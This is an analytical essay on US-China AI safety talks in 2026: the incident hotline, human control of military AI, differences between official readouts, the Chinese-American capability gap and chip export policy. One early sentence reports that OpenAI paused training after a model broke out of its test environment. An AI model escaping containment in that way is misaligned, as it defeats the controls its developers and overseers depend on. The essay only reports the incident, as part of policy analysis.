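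The commerce ministry's spokesperson announced the first AI session as part of the trade consultations, and he mentioned it only after tariff cuts and the new trade and investment bodies. This made a new dialogue with Washington look like routine business. Calling the session part of the consultations was also accurate about when and where the officials had met.

### What is known about the incident channel

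The incident channel is the most demanding step that both governments have announced, and Beijing may have found it easier to accept because the alarming news in the week of the September summit came from American companies. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment (Prescott 2026, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*). Chinese officials could reasonably have expected Washington to be the first to report an embarrassing incident through the channel.

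The channel may be only an agreement that Bessent and China's vice-premier will pick up their phones, according to Prescott. He cites a WIRED report that Trump had not approved a more formal version and that China "has been noncommittal" about it. Beijing did announce the channel, so the doubt is probably about its design. China's statement after the summit was one page long and gave little detail on any subject, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz noted that the governments had not explained what would count as an incident or how much they would tell each other.

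The Straits Times reported that on 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government had said by then that the channel was working.

Political pride can also stop people from using a hotline once it exists. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Something similar could happen if an American AI system caused damage in China and Chinese leaders thought taking the call would look like excusing the damage. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, so they seem to know about this weakness.

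### Shenzhen and human control of military AI

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He considered this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's readout did not mention such an agreement, only Xi's broader call to keep AI under human control.

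Bessent described the agreement in three different ways in the same interview. He first said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first rule could apply to a drone choosing its target, while the last would let the drone choose so long as a human had ordered the operation. If the two governments had agreed on a text, Bessent would probably have kept closer to it. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

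Perhaps Xi agreed to something close to what Bessent described, and Beijing didn't want to publicize a promise about the Chinese armed forces. Or perhaps Xi repeated his general line about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent reported the part that mattered most to Americans.

The second seems more likely. In Lima, once the two sides had agreed on the wording, Beijing published a commitment on nuclear weapons, which are more sensitive than most military uses of AI. It also published the declaration on nuclear risks that Xi, Trump and Putin made on the same day as the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing evidently does not mind announcing a security commitment shared with Washington when there is an agreed text. American officials also have a history of exaggerating vague Chinese assurances, as they did over missiles in the 1990s.

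The two accounts could also both be right. If AI must always remain under human control, humans should presumably control its use in war. But a general principle lets the Chinese armed forces decide what counts as control, and Bessent's narrower versions would give them less discretion.

### Where the "minimum guardrails" came from

Some reports also said that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to an NBC interview with Trump. He reportedly added that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum.

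BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, is a weak source for this. It also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain the tariff truce that expires in January, whereas a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said they were to settle the truce in December. Trump's interview with Fox News on the same trip is much better documented. The White House promoted it in *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), and Roll Call published a transcript, *Jacqui Heinrich and Laura Ingraham of Fox News Interview Donald Trump* (2026). Trump told Fox that both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), News Made Clear's summary of a Reuters report.

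The claim comes from Trump, not from a document that both governments approved. News Made Clear points out that the Chinese embassy's account of the meeting sets out no specific rules. If the leaders never defined the guardrails, Beijing had no specific concession to hide. Ordoñez (2026) notes in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* that Trump took no formal questions in China at the end of the trip, so reporters also had little chance to press him on the details while he was with Xi.

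### Whether the November round took place

Officials probably did not hold a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. The two governments had promised another round, but on the 24th Caixin still described it as forthcoming, and neither government appears to have published an account of one by the end of the month.

The White House could still say it had kept to the schedule. In September, Yonhap took the promised exchange to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi, and the two presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen.

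Beijing could have delayed the round as a quiet protest against the chip rule, but a protest has little use if nobody notices it. When Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024, it announced the decision and gave its reason. Slow preparation is a more ordinary explanation, and Washington had its own problems. Bessent had spoken openly of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, although he played them down after Shenzhen.

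### Whether American pressure stopped the talks

Washington put new pressure on China around several of these meetings, which gives a rough test of whether pressure makes Beijing stop talking about AI:

- **Geneva, May 2024:** A week before the talks, the Commerce Department withdrew some companies' licences to supply Huawei. On the day itself, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips. China attended and complained about the restrictions.
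- **Lima, November 2024:** About two weeks after the meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls. Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day, but it did not withdraw the nuclear commitment.
- **Beijing, May 2026:** Around the time of the summit, a House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking tools, according to Fudan University. The summit went ahead.
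- **Shenzhen, November 2026:** Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies in October and filed its rule on rented computing power three days before the leaders met. Beijing protested, and Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI.

In these cases Beijing protested or retaliated through trade without giving up what it had agreed on AI. But Xi had reasons besides AI to meet Trump in Shenzhen. China was hosting the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and the two governments were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Cancelling the meeting would have put both at risk, so the meeting is weak evidence of how Beijing approaches AI.

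Xi's statement on AI after the new measures was, if anything, slightly warmer than the one before. In September, according to the foreign ministry's readout, he said that the two countries could continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and keep it under human control. In November, according to Xinhua, he wanted them to "strengthen communication and coordination" against security risks and ensure that AI always remained under human control. The November text did not include his September line that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". That line would have sounded odd three days after the chip rule, though Chinese officials may simply have wanted a shorter text.

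Nor did the foreign minister, Wang Yi, harden his language when he spoke to American visitors about AI in October.

Friendly statements are easy to make, however, and the pressure may have affected more practical cooperation. Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange testing methods. In his interview afterwards, as Reuters reported it, he talked about human involvement in military decisions and did not mention testing. Chinese officials may well have been less willing to show Americans how they test their models in the week that Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. But they might have been unwilling anyway, or the exchange might only have been delayed.

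### American reluctance

American reluctance to regulate AI makes it hard to test how far Beijing would go. Two days before he received Xi at the White House in September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted new curbs. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed what he called "globalist regulation", but accepted that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management.

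Trump's public position was also tougher than what his officials were doing. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) described the two governments as discussing guardrails while Trump publicly rejected them. Political leaders who fear looking weak at home might behave this way, and in September the American president did. He may have worried about supporters who dislike regulation, or his officials may have gone further than he had.

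Trump has left himself some room to change course. After meeting Xi, he said he would not veto reasonable domestic AI safeguards, according to News Made Clear.

### How to interpret differences between readouts

Translation explains some differences and is the easiest cause to check. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting appeared in two English versions within an hour. In the first, on a Chinese government website, Xi said that he and Trump had established a "new positioning" for the relationship, while in the second it was a "new vision". That difference does not suggest a political dispute. The choice between "safety" and "security" as a translation of *anquan* matters more, so it is best to compare the Chinese original with the American text before drawing conclusions.

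Omissions are harder to interpret because readouts leave out much. The Chinese readout of Shenzhen also contained no tariff figures, although the two governments had spent months negotiating cuts, so the lack of a line on military AI is only mildly suspicious. The Chinese announcement in September is better evidence, because it matched the American one on the dialogue and the incident channel but omitted any agreement to use Trump's term.

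If Beijing were mainly worried about its own public, it would probably tell foreigners more than it tells people at home. Researchers could compare the foreign ministry's English and Chinese texts with each other and with the evening television news. A commitment that appeared only in English would suggest that Beijing feared a domestic reaction. If no commitment appeared in either language, Beijing might be hiding one from everyone, or it might not have made one.

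Journalists could help to identify real disagreements by asking Chinese officials directly, for example, whether Xi had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. If the foreign ministry denied it, that would suggest that Bessent had overstated the agreement. If it said yes, the omission from the readout probably meant little. An answer like the one about "super intelligence", in which China respected the American position without adopting it, would suggest that Beijing did not want to be seen agreeing or refusing. That would be the weakest evidence of the three, because Chinese spokespeople avoid many questions for no particular reason.

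Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments then publish the same sentence on military AI, as they did on nuclear weapons in Lima, Beijing will have shown that it is willing to make that commitment in public.

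## Whether Chinese AI progress raises or lowers resistance to safety concessions

What Xi is willing to promise in Miami may depend partly on how strong he thinks China's AI companies are. When Washington first restricted AI chip exports to all of China in October 2022, no Chinese company had anything like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the following month. By the summer of 2026, the best Chinese models were a few months behind the best American ones. If Beijing resists limits mainly because China is behind, its resistance should be weakening. But success could also persuade Chinese leaders that they don't need to concede anything.

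### What catching up might do

A freeze on AI development would lock in the American lead, so China has good reason to refuse one when it is far behind. As the gap narrows, China loses less from a freeze and can negotiate as an equal. Its leaders could then present a limit as a bargain between two great powers, which is easier to defend at home than terms set by a stronger country.

Confidence in Chinese AI might instead raise resistance to safety concessions. Leaders who expect China to overtake the United States have little reason to end the race early. If they have watched Chinese companies succeed despite export controls, they may also decide they can ignore American pressure over safety.

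The gap between Chinese and American AI may matter less than how powerful AI has become in absolute terms. An official who has seen a model break into a computer network will probably take warnings more seriously than one who has only seen a chatbot write poems, whichever country built the model. Such an official might favour limits even while China is behind.

These predictions are hard to tell apart because Chinese models have been catching up while models everywhere have become more dangerous. If Beijing is more willing to talk in 2026 than in 2022, either change could explain it. The effect of progress also depends on the kind of limit. As China closes the gap, a freeze becomes less harmful to it, but a common ceiling, which lets a follower catch up, becomes less useful.

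### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of what models can do. Every model that has led the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind when it came out in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI used tests that DeepSeek had not chosen, including some non-public ones that developers could not have prepared their models for.

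The eight-month gap is larger than it may sound. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves, and it scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. On a task that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving, V4 Pro would have about a 7 percent chance. On a well-known public test of graduate-level science, however, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and V4 Pro scored 90 percent.

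By most measures the gap then narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. On cyber tasks it matched an American model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), similarly found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. They had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

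In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in a comparison of how well they build web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, also argued that China had caught up.

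On more dangerous tasks, however, K3 trailed the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When the testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in a web browser's software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index exactly matched the earlier Chinese trend.

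Chinese leaders may hear that the AI gap with the US is smaller than CAISI estimates. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) had reported a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. A difference in test scores can shrink just because both countries' models are approaching full marks. But if Xi believes the smaller figures, they are a better guide to his confidence than CAISI's estimates.

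### What the gap leaves out

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways of measuring a gap in months. One can ask how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, or how long China will need to reach the present American level. The published estimates nearly all answer the first question. A Chinese official considering a ceiling would care more about the second, and the answer depends heavily on computing power.

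China is much weaker in computing. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated methods of distilling American models.

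Both supports weakened in late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told the newspaper that the company might need a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it lost all access to computing power overseas. Officials who know about these problems may be less confident than the headlines about K3 suggest.

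Chinese developers are attracting more users. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the past quarter because flagship models were too expensive. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* says Chinese models are becoming more popular, including in the United States, because they perform near the frontier at a fraction of the price.

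This success means China would give up more by accepting one possible safety concession. CAISI warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, so negotiators might propose a rule against publishing the most dangerous models. Such a rule would apply equally to both countries, but it would now interfere much more with how Chinese companies win customers.

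### Beijing's conduct in 2022, 2025 and 2026

If China's AI progress changes Beijing's attitude to safety concessions, that attitude should show some difference across the period just after the first AI chip controls, the months after DeepSeek's success, and the year of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

| | Late 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese capability | No rival to ChatGPT | DeepSeek's R1 comes close to the best American models on sale | Several companies a few months behind |
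| Official statements on risk | A position paper on AI ethics | Xi calls the risks "unprecedented" | The state security minister warns of AI cyberattacks |
| Domestic rules | Rules on deepfakes | Labels on AI-generated content | Stronger security assessments in the five-year plan |
| Talks with Washington | None on AI | Xi names AI as an area for cooperation in October | A dialogue and an agreed incident channel |
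| American policy | First controls on AI chips for all of China | Tariff war, then a truce | H200 sales allowed, rented computing restricted |

Beijing kept talking to Washington after the October 2022 controls. Xi met Biden in Bali five weeks later, and in December China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization. The two governments held no talks on AI, but before ChatGPT few leaders anywhere thought the subject urgent. Relations were also poor because Beijing had suspended several dialogues that August after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The lack of AI talks is therefore weak evidence that being behind made China unwilling to hold them.

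DeepSeek's success brought both more confidence and more caution. On 20 January 2025, the day the company released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a small meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's annual report. In February, Liang and other business leaders met Xi. In March, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". If Beijing believes this, it has little reason to make safety concessions in exchange for relief from export controls.

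In January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries should not accelerate AI without reliable brakes. At the Paris AI summit in February, China signed the joint statement, and Chinese institutions launched an AI safety association as a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. In September, a revised official framework gave more attention to the risk of people losing control of AI. The year's events fit the pattern Singer and Sheehan found in earlier Chinese regulation, in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong. However, the new rules were fairly mild, and officials continued to promote the industry.

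Success also made Liang and his competitors harder for foreigners to meet. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain one of them, as it had sought to detain Huawei's Meng Wanzhou. Exchanging testing methods depends on such people, and even a modest exchange could become harder to arrange as Chinese models improve and Beijing has more to protect.

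In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, according to ABC News. He also worried about deepfakes that spread political rumours. His warning supports the idea that more capable systems make leaders take AI risk seriously, but he was describing American models in hostile hands. An official who agreed with him might want an incident channel, or might want China to build equally powerful models as fast as possible.

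The agreements of September 2026 came while Chinese companies were losing ground in the rankings and American models were becoming more capable. This timing makes concern about the technology itself a slightly better explanation for the agreements than growing equality between the two countries. The evidence is weak, though, because a drop of a few places in a ranking is unlikely to have changed Xi's mind within two months, and China Daily wrote that the gap was still closing.

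### The American chips China hardly bought

Washington has twice offered Chinese companies better access to American chips, and Beijing has discouraged them from taking full advantage of it. This shows that Chinese leaders will give up some of that access to avoid depending on the United States.

Nvidia designed the H20, a deliberately weak chip, for China after the 2023 controls. It scores about 2,400 on the Commerce Department's measure of processing performance, against 15,800 for the H100, but its memory makes it useful for running trained models. When Washington required a licence for it in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the Trump administration said it would grant licences after all.

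Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the change on CNBC on 15 July. He said the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". He was trying to reassure Americans that sales would keep China dependent. To Chinese officials, his remarks confirmed what Xi had told them about foreign technology for more than a decade.

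On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips had "backdoors" that would let outsiders track them or switch them off, which Nvidia denied. The concern had some basis, because members of Congress had recently proposed that exported chips should report their location. In August officials pressed Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on it. The Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks "insulting", and that regulators had discouraged purchases partly in response.

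In December 2025 Trump offered to allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. According to Reuters reports in January 2026, Chinese officials first told customs agents that the chip was not permitted, then approved a first batch for several large companies. In April Lutnick said that Nvidia had still not sold any, and a Chinese analyst in Global Times blamed uncertain American policy and security concerns. By July a few had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

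The department had approved far more. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May it had cleared 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. That is more than 1,100 times the amount that counts as significant under the November rule on rented computing. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said on 20 November that he had seen "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind".

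Bessent's explanation is probably incomplete. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, which suggests those customers wanted them. Nvidia said licensing had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions. It had stopped shipments to China by mid-November, even though it still had approvals. Bessent also had a reason to emphasise weak demand, because a congressional committee had published the number of approvals the day before.

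### Pride, security fears or industrial policy

The Financial Times report is the best evidence that pride motivates Beijing. Senior leaders took offence and regulators acted soon afterwards, as one would expect from a government that hated appearing to accept a favour from Washington. But Beijing also held back when the H200 was offered without a comparable insult. It then approved some purchases, which a government acting mainly from pride would have found embarrassing.

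Fear of spying explains the summons to Nvidia, but it doesn't easily explain why Chinese companies rented large amounts of American computing power in foreign data centres, where Washington could more easily watch them or cut them off. If Beijing thought Nvidia's chips were dangerous in themselves, it should have objected to this as well. A simpler explanation is that Beijing feared Washington would change its mind. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it in July, then allowed the H200 and restricted rented chips within a year. A company that planned its data centres around American permission would have been taking a risk.

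Industrial policy fits the whole record best, because each H200 in a Chinese data centre could replace a Huawei chip, while renting computing power in Malaysia takes fewer sales from Chinese chipmakers. In late 2025, according to Reuters, Beijing also told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. Selective approval of H200s would let the biggest developers keep training competitive models while leaving most of the market to domestic suppliers.

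The three motives support one another, and an official could hold all of them. Lutnick's remark probably had more effect on when Beijing acted and how openly it complained than on whether it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and it ran into technical problems. Chinese leaders will evidently slow one of their best AI companies for a goal they consider important enough. They made that choice themselves and expected it to make China stronger later. Accepting an American demand to cap computing power would have neither advantage, but a Chinese decision to limit dangerous training runs might have both if leaders came to think that an accident could set back the whole industry.

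The episode also affects what Washington could offer in return for a safety concession. Permission to buy H200s is worth less to Beijing than it might seem, because Beijing would ration the purchases anyway. Access to rented computing might be worth more, since Chinese companies used it heavily until Washington restricted it in November.

### What analysts expect

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued in Paris in February 2025 that poor relations with the United States were hindering the management of AI risk just as the science was advancing. In her view, better Chinese models make cooperation more necessary but do not bring it about while the two governments distrust each other. By contrast, Zhou Hongyi argued in 2023 that failing to develop such systems was the greatest insecurity. His argument gives China a reason to keep developing them however advanced its models become.

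American analysts also differ on how far the two countries can cooperate. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but competition makes it very difficult for them to act together aggressively. Other analysts in the same article thought modest steps were possible. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reports the view that K3 exposed the limits of American chip controls. Chinese officials who share that view might conclude that Washington has little left to threaten them with.

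Chinese progress has a clearer effect on the American side of the bargain. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, used K3 to argue against regulating American developers. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A narrow gap may therefore make a mutual cap easier for Beijing to accept but harder for Washington to offer. With a wide gap, Americans could slow down with less risk of losing their lead, but China would object to staying behind.

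### Why a few moments cannot isolate the effect

Three periods are too few to show how capability affects Beijing's willingness to concede, even if the measures of capability were perfect. American policy also changed in each period. Between R1 and K3, the United States had a new president, a tariff war, a truce and several reversals on chips. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July 2026, just before K3, Anthropic was urging tighter export controls because Chinese companies were catching up. Chinese progress thus provokes American pressure, which may make Beijing more defensive. A study that compared only capability with Chinese statements could not separate the effect of progress from the effect of that pressure.

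The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in September 2026. If Beijing agreed to a dialogue because its main rivals seemed ready to restrain themselves, neither China's own progress nor the danger of AI would be the main reason.

No one offered Beijing the same cap in both 2022 and 2026. China agreed to more talks in 2026, but more were on offer by then.

The restriction on rented computing could provide a better comparison if it makes China fall further behind while models everywhere keep improving. Beijing should then become less interested in limits if it mainly wants to negotiate as an equal, but more interested if it mainly fears the technology. The comparison would still be imperfect because the restriction would also have angered Beijing, though its response to proposals from other countries would help separate the effect of that anger from the effect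 of falling behind.
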